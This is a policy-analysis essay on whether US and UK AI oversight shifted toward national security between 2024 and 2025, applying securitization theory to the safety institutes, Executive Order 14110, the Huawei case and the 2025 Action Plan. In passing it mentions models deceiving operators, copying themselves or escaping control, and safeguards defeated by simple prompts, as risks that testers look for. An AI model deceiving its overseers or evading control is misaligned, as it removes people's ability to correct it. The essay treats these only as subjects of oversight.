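# Signs of AI securitization in US and UK policy, 2024 to 2025

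## What civilian AI oversight existed before October 2024?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is securitized when people come to treat it as a security threat that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Between October 2024 and December 2025, the US and UK governments took steps that tied AI more closely to national security. President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. Both countries renamed the institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities. The Pentagon signed contracts with AI companies, and the Trump administration took a stake in the chipmaker Intel and started an AI programme in the national laboratories. Some of these steps may show AI policy passing from civilian bodies to security agencies, while others may have more to do with deregulation or industrial policy.

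Before October 2024, civilian oversight of AI safety in both countries was new and fairly light. Civilian oversight here means scrutiny of AI risks by bodies outside the military and intelligence services, under ordinary law and largely in public. Each country had a safety institute that was less than a year old and could not stop a company from releasing a model. In the United States, an executive order also required the largest developers to report to the government. Security officials and security concerns were part of these arrangements from the first months, so their presence in 2025 is not by itself a sign of change.

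### Frontier models, testing, safety and security

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on a version of this definition at the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applies the term to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and to narrower systems that could cause harm on the same scale.

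Pre-deployment testing evaluates an AI model for dangerous capabilities before its developer releases it. The British AI Safety Institute (2024) described several methods. Testers can put a fixed set of questions to many models and compare the answers, which is quick but shallow. They can bring in specialists to probe a model and try to break its safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. They can measure "uplift", or how much further a person gets with a harmful task using the model than using a search engine. And they can give a model tools and a goal and watch what it does by itself. The institute's researchers found that models' accuracy on one set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Working with the company Faculty AI, they also found that simple prompts got past a model's safeguards immediately.

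AI safety concerns harm from any cause, while AI security concerns harm from an adversary. A medical chatbot that gives a wrong dose is a safety problem but not a security one. A spy stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, is a security problem. Much of what testers look for falls under both. For example, a person who uses a chatbot to help grow a pathogen is an adversary, and the result is also a harm from AI.

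The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) used "AI safety" to cover harms of every kind, whether deliberate or accidental, including physical, psychological, social and economic harms. It used "AI security" only for protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft or leaks. The pathogen case therefore counted as safety. A later switch from one term to the other could mean that some work had stopped, or only that the same work had a new label.

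### The UK AI Safety Institute

The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 and gave £100 million. Its stated purpose at first was to help the country adopt safe AI. Ministers had already renamed the body once to stress danger, well before the 2025 name change. On 7 September 2023 it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and ministers told UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its work on systems that could threaten "public safety and global security".

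The Frontier AI Taskforce sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry whose ministers answered to Parliament for it. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) named seven members of an advisory board, three of whom held national security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security. The other four were two AI researchers, a family doctor and the prime minister's representative for the summit.

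The research staff came instead from universities, companies such as DeepMind and Microsoft, and AI safety non-profits, and the taskforce's director came from the prime minister's domestic private office. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed a single frontier AI researcher. He gave cyberattacks and biological threats as examples of what the new team should worry about. But he argued for having a government team on the grounds that AI companies should not assess their own work, an argument one might also make about auditors or drug trials.

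Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that the taskforce would become a permanent institute, as the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). It opened on the second day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances, and three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing safety research and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Evaluators would look at four things:

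- capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, in cyber operations, biology, chemistry and disinformation
- effects on society, such as bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy
- the strength of a system's own safeguards
- loss of control, for example through a model that deceives its operators or copies itself

Ministers also gave a security reason for putting this work inside the state. They argued that only governments could run tests that touched on national security, because the testers would need very sensitive knowledge. The institute would draw on defence and intelligence specialists for those tests.

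The institute was well funded for the field. The government promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. But it had little power. It was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and took no responsibility for release decisions. Its access to models depended on companies' promises, which no law required them to keep.

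The summit gave that promise some diplomatic support. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the second day, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta joined eleven governments, counting the EU as one, in backing tests before and after release. The tests were to cover "critical national security, safety and societal risks". Cooperation on testing centred on a group of trusted states from the beginning. China had signed the general declaration but was not among the eleven, who also spoke of working with governments that had "aligned interests".

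By February 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute had about two dozen researchers. Its work on misuse had two streams, one on chemical and biological capabilities and one on cyber offence, and other teams worked on societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. The British system operated largely in public, but the institute kept its methods confidential so that developers could not game the tests, and it planned to publish only a selection of results, leaving out sensitive or national security material.

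### The US AI Safety Institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), in a speech in the UK on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit. MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* reported that it would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards for industry. The law firm Akin Gump's summary of its remit, in *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), lists standards for safety and testing, the authentication of AI-made content, the reduction of algorithmic discrimination and support for AI that preserves privacy, but not intelligence or defence.

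Congress gave the institute very little money for this work. Its first budget, for fiscal 2024, was up to $10 million, according to Senate Democrats in *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI Safety* (2024) that Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore had all announced more, though it acknowledged that the figures were not strictly comparable. The White House asked for more in its fiscal 2025 proposal, requesting $65 million for the Commerce Department's AI work, including the institute, according to IAPS in *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*.

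Like its British counterpart, the US AISI relied on voluntary cooperation. Its guidance was not binding, and it could test models under agreements that two developers signed in August 2024. A consortium of companies and other organisations, with about 280 members by that autumn, contributed to its work. An executive order gave a different part of the Commerce Department the power to demand information from developers.

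### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The 36-page order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), affected most of the federal government. Section 4.2 mattered most to frontier developers because it directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from any company building, or intending to build, a "dual-use foundation model".

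Such a model had to have tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It also had to be good, or easy to make good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's order gave three examples: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. Unlike the first two, the third does not require an adversary, and it was the risk that AI safety researchers outside government had emphasized most.

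Until the Commerce Department wrote more precise criteria, the reporting requirements were based on computing power. A company had to report any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, with the threshold set at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that capacity, running continuously at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general threshold for models in about eleven and a half days.

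Developers had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model's weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST issued guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, influence events or replicate itself. The order gave officials no power to block a release based on this information.

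The legal authority for these reporting requirements was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president ensure that American industry can supply the national defence, including by demanding information from companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September, in the Federal Register (2024), it proposed to make the reports quarterly. It expected the rule to apply to between zero and fifteen companies and would treat their answers as confidential.

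The bureau's justification for the rule was the most military part of the civilian system. It argued that makers of weapons, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software would want to build frontier models into their products, so the government had to know who was developing such models and whether the models were reliable and secure. The government also had to be ready to ensure that the models were "available to the defense industrial base". By this reasoning, a red-team result could both warn of a danger to the public and help officials decide whether a model was fit for defence work.

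The significance of this defence language is disputed. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, objected that Biden had stretched the act far beyond its scope to regulate AI. If that is right, the administration used the defence language at least partly to get safety information, because Congress had passed no law to obtain it and an old defence statute was available. The bureau presented the defence need as real. Either way, the only legal duty on frontier developers to report their models and tests rested on national defence, and the reports were not public. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), companies had reported test results, training plans and computing clusters under this duty by October 2024.

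Other parts of the order gave tasks directly to security agencies. The Energy Department had to build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to study the misuse of AI for such weapons, and the Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. Biden also asked his national security staff to draft, within 270 days, a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. The October 2024 memorandum therefore came from the same order as most of the civilian programme.

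### Bias, privacy and discrimination

The order's civil provisions were broad. In the Federal Register text, Biden told the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of civil rights law against discrimination by automated systems, and to report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail and police surveillance. The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring, and the housing department had to publish guidance on tenant screening. Health officials had to draw up plans covering bias, privacy and patient safety. Three of the order's eight principles covered workers, consumers and privacy.

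Most of these tasks fell to departments that were not involved in testing frontier models. A president could therefore end much of the federal work on AI discrimination without changing the US AISI by revoking the order, as President Trump did in January 2025.

In Britain, the AI Safety Institute, the body that tested AI models, studied the same concerns. In its own experiment on bias, a language model played a teenager's friend and recommended a career. The researchers varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations, which they used as a proxy for social class. When the teenager liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13%, and the model usually suggested becoming a historian instead. The study involved no adversary, so it is a good indication of what "safety" covered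 at the time. The researchers planned more work like this, focusing on psychological effects and on how AI changes what people believe.

### Events from October 2024 to December 2025

- **24 October 2024:** President Biden signs the National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25).
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **February 2025:** The UK government renames the UK AISI the AI Security Institute.
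- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames the US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **June and July 2025:** The Pentagon awards contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.
- **August 2025:** The US government agrees to take a stake in Intel.
- **November 2025:** President Trump launches the Genesis Mission, an AI programme built around the national laboratories.
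- **11 December 2025:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws, which the Federal Register printed as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

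## What is securitization, and how would it show in AI policy?

Governments treat some dangers as matters of national survival and leave others, including some that kill far more people, to ordinary politics. Securitization theory is an attempt to explain how a subject moves from ordinary politics to security. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) gave the standard account in *Security*. They argued that security is a particular kind of politics rather than a fixed list of military topics, so leaders can bring almost any subject into it, including the economy and the environment. Other scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School, after the city where they developed it.

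Suppose a defence minister tells parliament that a hostile state's AI could shut down the power grid, and asks for the right to seize data centres. In securitization theory, the minister is the securitizing actor. The grid is the "referent object", the thing the minister wants to protect, and the hostile state's AI is the threat. Parliament is the audience, and seizing data centres is the exceptional measure. So far the minister has only made a securitizing move. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) quotes the 1998 book as holding that an issue becomes securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such".

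The Copenhagen scholars compared such a speech to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words is the act. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, in which a community comes to share the view that it faces an existential threat, which makes it possible to call for "urgent and exceptional measures". The definition leaves open whether the threat is real, so calling a policy securitized does not imply that officials invented the danger.

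The same scholars worried that security politics leads to escalating responses outside the normal limits of law and politics, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025). A classic case is the security dilemma, in which one state arms to defend itself, its neighbours cannot tell defence from preparation for attack, and they arm too, which leaves everyone less secure.

In AI policy, officials can treat either the technology itself or a rival country that gets ahead in it as the threat. Those who fear the technology have reason to test and restrict models, while those who fear a rival have reason to build faster and drop restrictions. Both groups can speak of national security, so an observer can infer little from that phrase alone about what a government will do.

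### Security through routine

The Paris School, a group of scholars around Didier Bigo, studied office work rather than the dramatic moments that Buzan and his co-authors looked for. These scholars argue that police officers, border guards and intelligence officers turn a subject into a security matter through databases, technical tools and working habits, often without anyone declaring an emergency. Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, quotes Bigo's description of security as "an attempt at insecuritisation of daily life by the security professionals", meaning that these professions encourage unease and then offer themselves as the remedy.

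Bigo also argued that security work tends to spread. Once the same officials handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking, they come to see all four as one connected problem and stop considering them in other ways, such as in terms of social inequality. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), which Bigo co-wrote, describes how armies took on anti-terrorism duties inside their own countries. Governments usually justified this by an exceptional threat, but Bigo and his co-authors did not expect a simple return to the old arrangement afterwards, because the work had already changed which professions did what.

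Bourbeau thinks each school is incomplete, because researchers who study only emergencies miss gradual change and those who study only routines cannot explain sudden turns. He suggests two ways the two might combine. A speech may come first and routine work then make the change last, or officials may quietly change their practices and leaders may justify them later. The British AI taskforce fits the second sequence better, since the director of GCHQ was on its advisory board in 2023, long before the institute that grew out of it had "security" in its name.

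### Managing a risk and fighting a threat

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, objected that many policies with a security flavour are not securitization. He distinguished threats, which cause harm directly and are met with defence, from risks, which lie in the conditions that make harm possible and are met with long-term precautions. He called turning an issue into a risk "riskification". Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, quote his summary of it as "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm". Typical measures include preparedness, planning for several possible futures and making the protected thing less vulnerable.

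Most of the civilian oversight that existed before October 2024 was risk management in this sense, because it looked for dangerous capabilities without singling out an enemy. A ban on one country's models would be closer to defence against a threat.

Corry's distinction is not always easy to apply. Morsut and Engen class COVID-19 lockdowns as risk measures because the authorities explained them openly and the public saw them as legitimate. Yet few peacetime measures are as exceptional as a lockdown. For AI, the distinction is most useful when one asks whether officials have named an enemy and whether they intend their measures to last.

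### Objections to the theory

Critics of securitization theory complain most about its treatment of the audience. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde made the audience's consent essential but were vague about who the audience is and how to tell whether it has agreed. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out that in the original account a threat need only gain "enough resonance" to make emergency measures possible. A researcher could treat a policy change as proof of acceptance, but policies change gradually, and using that acceptance to explain the policy would be circular.

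There can also be several audiences. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, and the invasion went ahead. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka therefore suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement lets the government act. For AI, this audience will often be a legislature, though a president who acts by executive order may not need anyone's vote.

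"Exceptional" is just as hard to define. Tugba Basaran, one of Bigo's co-authors, studied the waiting zones that states create inside airports and found that quite ordinary laws had established policies that looked exceptional. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka take her work to show that exceptional measures cannot be the test for securitization. American law adds another difficulty, because presidents keep dozens of declared national emergencies in force at once, some of them for decades. President Biden's reporting duty for AI developers was based on a Korean War statute, but developers received a survey.

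Scholars have also studied mostly successful cases, which may make securitization look more common than it is. Bourbeau notes that followers of the Paris School give little guidance on how to tell a security practice from any other political practice. On a loose reading, one intelligence officer on an advisory board would count as securitization. Dramatic language is also a poor sign of securitization. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, Methmann and Rothe (2012) found that apocalyptic images are common in global climate politics but rarely lead to exceptional measures. Governments mostly went on managing climate change as a risk.

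### Six tests for AI policy

Given these objections, no single sign can settle whether a government has securitized AI. Six signs together give a fairer reading:

- threat language: officials describe AI, or a rival's AI, as a danger to the nation, and a body that can authorise action agrees
- authority: the power to test, approve or restrict AI moves from civilian departments to military or intelligence agencies
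- secrecy: officials classify rules, test results or decisions of a kind that they used to publish
- exceptional legal powers: governments use emergency declarations, wartime statutes or exemptions from normal review
- security money: defence and intelligence budgets pay for a growing share of public work on AI
- displacement of civil concerns: work on bias, privacy, discrimination or workers' rights gives way to security work

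Two of the signs, threat language and exceptional powers, come from the Copenhagen School. The other four draw more on the Paris School, because agencies can gain authority, money and secrecy without public drama.

Each sign has to be a change from 2024. Both governments already kept some test results confidential, so doing the same in 2025 would not be evidence of securitization. It also matters whether an agency gives advice or has authority, because an intelligence agency that helps design a test for biological risks has less power than one that decides whether a company may release a model.

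### What rival explanations would predict

Some of these signs could have causes other than securitization. A government may want fewer rules for companies (deregulation) or stronger domestic firms (industrial policy). Its armed forces may be buying useful software (ordinary procurement). Or officials may have good evidence of a danger and take measures that fit it (a proportionate response).

| Test | Securitization | Deregulation | Industrial policy | Ordinary procurement | Proportionate response |
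|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat language | Danger to the nation | Burdens on business | Jobs and market leadership | Needs of the buyer | Specific dangers, with evidence |
| Authority | Moves to security agencies | Shrinks across government | Moves to trade, finance or energy officials | Military decides only about its own tools | Security agencies take the work that needs their expertise |
| Secrecy | Spreads to general oversight | Little change, or less to keep secret | Mostly commercial secrets | Covers particular military uses | Covers hazardous details |
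| Legal powers | Emergency or wartime powers | Repeal of existing powers | Subsidies, loans, tariffs, shareholdings | Standard contracts | Limited powers, with review |
| Money | Security share of AI spending rises | Cuts to oversight | Factories, chips and energy | Defence budget buys products | Follows the evidence |
| Civil concerns | Lose out to security work | Dropped, along with security checks | Neglected | Unaffected | Continue |

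Deregulation and securitization are easiest to confuse in cases of displacement, because a government pursuing either might end work on algorithmic bias. Tests for cyber and biological dangers are a better way to distinguish them, since a deregulating government would tend to drop those too, while a securitizing one would keep or expand them, perhaps in a different agency.

Ministers who want to subsidise a chip factory often say that national security depends on it, so industrial policy can sound like securitization. The terms of the deal are better evidence of the motive, which looks economic if the state asks for jobs and a financial return, and more related to security if it asks for guaranteed military supply or a say over foreign customers. For procurement, the test is whether being a customer gives the military influence over models that civilians use.

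A proportionate response is the hardest to distinguish from securitization, because the theory does not cover whether a threat is real, and a policy can be both securitized and justified. The best available check is whether officials publish evidence of the danger, choose measures that would reduce it, and relax those measures if the evidence weakens. Secrecy makes this check harder because outsiders cannot assess withheld evidence.

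### Huawei and the 5G networks

The exclusion of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, shows how the tests apply to a finished case. American and British officials feared that the Chinese state could use Huawei's equipment in 5G mobile networks for spying or disruption. The two governments reached much the same outcome through different processes.

The threat language was strongest in Washington. The House Intelligence Committee warned American companies against Huawei in 2012, and in May 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign threats to communications technology, using the statutory phrase "unusual and extraordinary threat". In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove Huawei equipment, with little opposition. British ministers preferred the term "high risk vendor". In January 2020 they decided to keep Huawei out of the sensitive core of the 5G network and cap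 its share of the rest at 35%, which is a good example of Corry's risk management. Dozens of Conservative MPs rebelled that March because they wanted a tougher line. Securitization theory describes an actor persuading an audience, but these MPs were part of the audience and already wanted to go further than the government.

Civilians formally kept authority over the Huawei decisions. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to the company, and the Federal Communications Commission, the civilian telecoms regulator, stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on its equipment. In Britain the digital secretary announced the decisions, but the crucial technical judgement came from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. When American sanctions in May 2020 cut Huawei off from chips made with US technology, the centre advised that it could no longer be confident about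 the security of future Huawei products. In July ministers banned new purchases of Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove all of the company's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. A test of authority based only on which minister signed the decision would overlook GCHQ's role.

The record on secrecy is mixed. The House committee put part of its case in a classified annex. Britain was more open. A board overseeing a special evaluation centre for Huawei products published yearly reports. Its 2019 report described serious engineering defects, which the British cyber agency did not attribute to Chinese state interference. But the law that Parliament later passed allows ministers to withhold from Parliament their orders to telecoms companies where national security requires it.

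The two countries differed most in the legal powers they used. Trump used an emergency declaration alongside ordinary export controls. British ministers announced a ban in July 2020, but Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act only in November 2021, through the normal procedure. The British outcome was just as severe, which supports Basaran's point about ordinary law.

Little of the money came from defence budgets. Congress set aside $1.9 billion in 2020, and about $3 billion more in 2024, for the civilian regulator to reimburse small carriers that replaced Chinese equipment. British operators bore most of their own costs. Even so, security clearly displaced the civil aims of speed, price and competition. Ministers told Parliament that their decisions on Huawei would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion, and removing Huawei left British operators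 with two main suppliers, Nokia and Ericsson.

The Huawei case therefore meets the tests for threat language and displacement, but meets the test for exceptional powers only in the United States. The evidence on authority, secrecy and money is partial or weak. Deregulation and procurement explain little of the case, although Congress began in 2018 by restricting what federal agencies could buy. Economic rivalry explains more. In May 2019 Trump called Huawei very dangerous and in the same remarks suggested that it might be part of a trade deal, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a threat to national survival. The British policy of January 2020 fits best as a proportionate response. The later British ban is harder to classify, because the immediate reason for it was American sanctions, not the discovery of a Chinese back door.

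### The language of US policy texts

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) uses securitization theory to compare which ideas appear close together in official AI texts from the United States, the European Union and China. The texts cover 2023 to 2025 and include laws, strategies and executive instruments such as Biden's Executive Order 14110.

They slid a window of 15 tokens (words or set phrases) along the texts and recorded which terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair by comparing how often the two terms shared a window with how often chance would put them there. The score, called normalised pointwise mutual information, runs from −1 to 1:

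NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

Here P is the share of windows that contain a term or a pair. Guo and Zhang built a network from the pairs that scored well, but made an exception to keep basic terms such as "AI" and "safety". They then measured each term's degree centrality (the share of other terms it connects to directly) and its eigenvector centrality (which is higher for terms whose neighbours are well connected).

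In the American network, "risk" had the highest degree centrality, at 0.388, followed by "AI" and "right" at 0.367 and "privacy" at 0.347. "Safety" scored 0.286 and "security" 0.245. Education had the highest eigenvector score (0.437), followed by employment and finance (both 0.401), justice (0.385) and health (0.357). "Security" scored only 0.013. The closest neighbours of "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability". Guo and Zhang concluded that the United States follows a "market-liberal logic", treating AI as a system to improve and its dangers as risks for each sector to manage. That is much closer to Corry's riskification than to a war footing, and it counts against securitization on the test of threat language.

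The evidence is thin, though. Guo and Zhang count only 25 uses of "security" in the American texts, which is surprisingly few for a corpus that includes Executive Order 14110. Their method merges some set phrases into single tokens, which may have hidden some uses, but they do not publish a full list of documents, so readers cannot check. The link between safety and robustness is weaker still. "Robustness" appears in 15 windows, 14 of them shared with "safety". If the window moves one token at a time, a word that occurs once falls into exactly 15 windows, so the strongest association in the American results seems to rest on a single use of "robustness". The same arithmetic applies to "reliability".

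Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts record what governments intend, which may differ from what officials do. Their method also cannot detect classified rules, budgets or transfers of staff. They pooled all three years of data, so their figures cannot show whether American policy language changed after October 2024 or after the change of president in January 2025. They did not study the United Kingdom.

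## Who presented AI as a national security matter, and who accepted it?

Between June 2024 and July 2025, researchers, companies and officials all described advanced AI as a matter of national security. Some wanted the state to take charge of building it, while others wanted government tests, tighter export controls or relief from regulation. Lawmakers in Washington and London broadly accepted that AI mattered for security but did not approve the most drastic proposals. Polls in both countries found strong public support for safety rules.

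### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on where AI was heading. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be in charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He did not think this required full nationalisation, and suggested that it might look more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing.

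Aschenbrenner gave several reasons why private companies could not do this alone. He argued that superintelligence would probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, that China would steal the models unless intelligence agencies helped protect them, and that no chief executive should command such a weapon. He also thought regulators could not cope with decisions such as whether to delay a training run when a model showed signs of danger and a rival was catching up. He expected exceptional measures, with researchers facing constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave".

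In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its first recommendation was that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commissioners defined as AI that matches or beats humans at every mental task. They wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. President Biden had used the same act to make developers report on their models, whereas the commissioners wanted to use it to speed up AI development.

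All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but it contained 32 recommendations, including one on US import duty on cheap online purchases, so the vote is weak evidence of how strongly each of them felt about AGI. It is unclear whether they got the idea from Aschenbrenner. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might secure such a project, notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before his essay made it widely known.

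### DeepSeek and the Paris speech

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry and said companies should compete harder. Some members of Congress went further. Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning trade with China in AI technology, and two House members introduced a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. In April, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security.

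Two American AI companies responded differently to DeepSeek's R1 model. OpenAI (2025) was mainly worried about China as a rival. It thought R1 was at best as good as several American models, but took it as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It also compared DeepSeek to Huawei and warned that the Chinese state could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models. Anthropic (2025) shared the worry about a rival country, but was also concerned about what anyone might do with a future model that had weak safeguards. It did not find dangerous capabilities in R1 itself, but R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the person asking made a malicious purpose obvious.

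Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He had come to talk about opportunity. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities, none of which was about defence: American technology as the global standard, no excessive regulation, no ideological bias in AI, and growth that benefits workers.

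According to The American Bazaar, Vance warned in his speech that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. But his supporters mostly welcomed the speech for other reasons. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of European regulation, and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, liked the move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The speech is better evidence of deregulation than of securitization, because Vance asked for fewer rules and presented AI itself as an opportunity.

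### What companies and campaigners asked for

On 6 February 2025, a few days before Vance's speech, the White House asked the public what its planned AI strategy should include, with replies due by 15 March. Just Security listed AI companies, think tanks, a civil liberties group and news publishers among those who replied.

OpenAI used national security to support several requests that would also help its business. It wanted companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government to get relief from state laws in return. It noted that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. It also wanted to keep training its models on copyrighted material and called this "a matter of national security", arguing that Chinese developers would use such material whatever the law said. For new AI infrastructure, it suggested a national security waiver from environmental reviews,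 and it suggested priority orders under the Defense Production Act for data centre equipment such as gas turbines and transformers.

These arguments may be sincere, but OpenAI had a financial interest in all of them. The New York Times and other publishers were already suing it over copyright. With the security argument, OpenAI presented a dispute between companies over payment as a question of whether America would lose to China.

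Anthropic asked for more government involvement. It wanted the Trump administration to keep the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and to have defence and intelligence agencies advise on tests of powerful models. It thought the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI posed them. It also wanted export controls to cover the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China. Like OpenAI, it had commercial interests at stake, and it asked the government to buy more AI and to build 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for the industry by 2027.

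OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about regulation, and Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, found that the industry was also divided over how to counter China. Google, for example, wanted export controls that protected national security but let American companies sell AI services abroad. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked to move AI oversight to the Pentagon, but both wanted closer everyday ties with security agencies, including faster security clearances and access to classified intelligence about threats. The Paris School considers this kind of routine contact more important than speeches.

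Some AI safety groups also adopted the language of security. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, defended the US AI Safety Institute as a way "to protect national security" and pointed to cyber and biological risks (ARI, 2025). IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) advised on how to "deny advantages to adversaries". By then Trump had revoked Biden's order and Vance had dismissed safety as a topic, so security was probably the best argument left for keeping a civilian testing body.

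### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July 2025, opens with a statement from Trump that "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance is "a national security imperative". Three officials signed the introduction: the president's science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio in his role as national security adviser. In the press release, the White House (2025) quoted Rubio calling victory in the AI race "non-negotiable".

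The plan's measures were less military than its language. Only two of its 30 policy headings, one on military adoption and one on secure data centres, are specifically about AI for the armed forces or intelligence agencies. Under the first heading, "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", officials proposed to find and repeal federal rules that held AI back, and to limit some federal funding for states whose AI laws might make that funding less effective. Other headings cover factories, the electricity grid, worker training and scientific data. Most of these measures are deregulation or industrial policy with a security justification.

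Some parts of the White House's plans fit securitization better than deregulation. It wanted intelligence agencies to work with the Energy and Commerce Departments to collect and share information on foreign frontier AI projects. It also planned tighter chip export controls, government evaluation of national security risks in frontier models, and spending on biosecurity. A government interested only in deregulation would have had little reason to keep the evaluations or the biosecurity spending.

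The plan also directed NIST, the standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk. This displaced civil concerns, but officials justified it by objecting to what they called "social engineering agendas", not by citing security. The change therefore has more to do with a partisan argument about bias than with securitization or any of the rival explanations.

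The companies had made their arguments to the White House in March, and its AI Action Plan shows which ones it accepted. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. The White House was sympathetic to OpenAI's arguments about state laws. The plan did not include a Manhattan Project for AGI. It also did not mention copyright, but Trump sided with the industry on that issue in a speech the day the plan was released.

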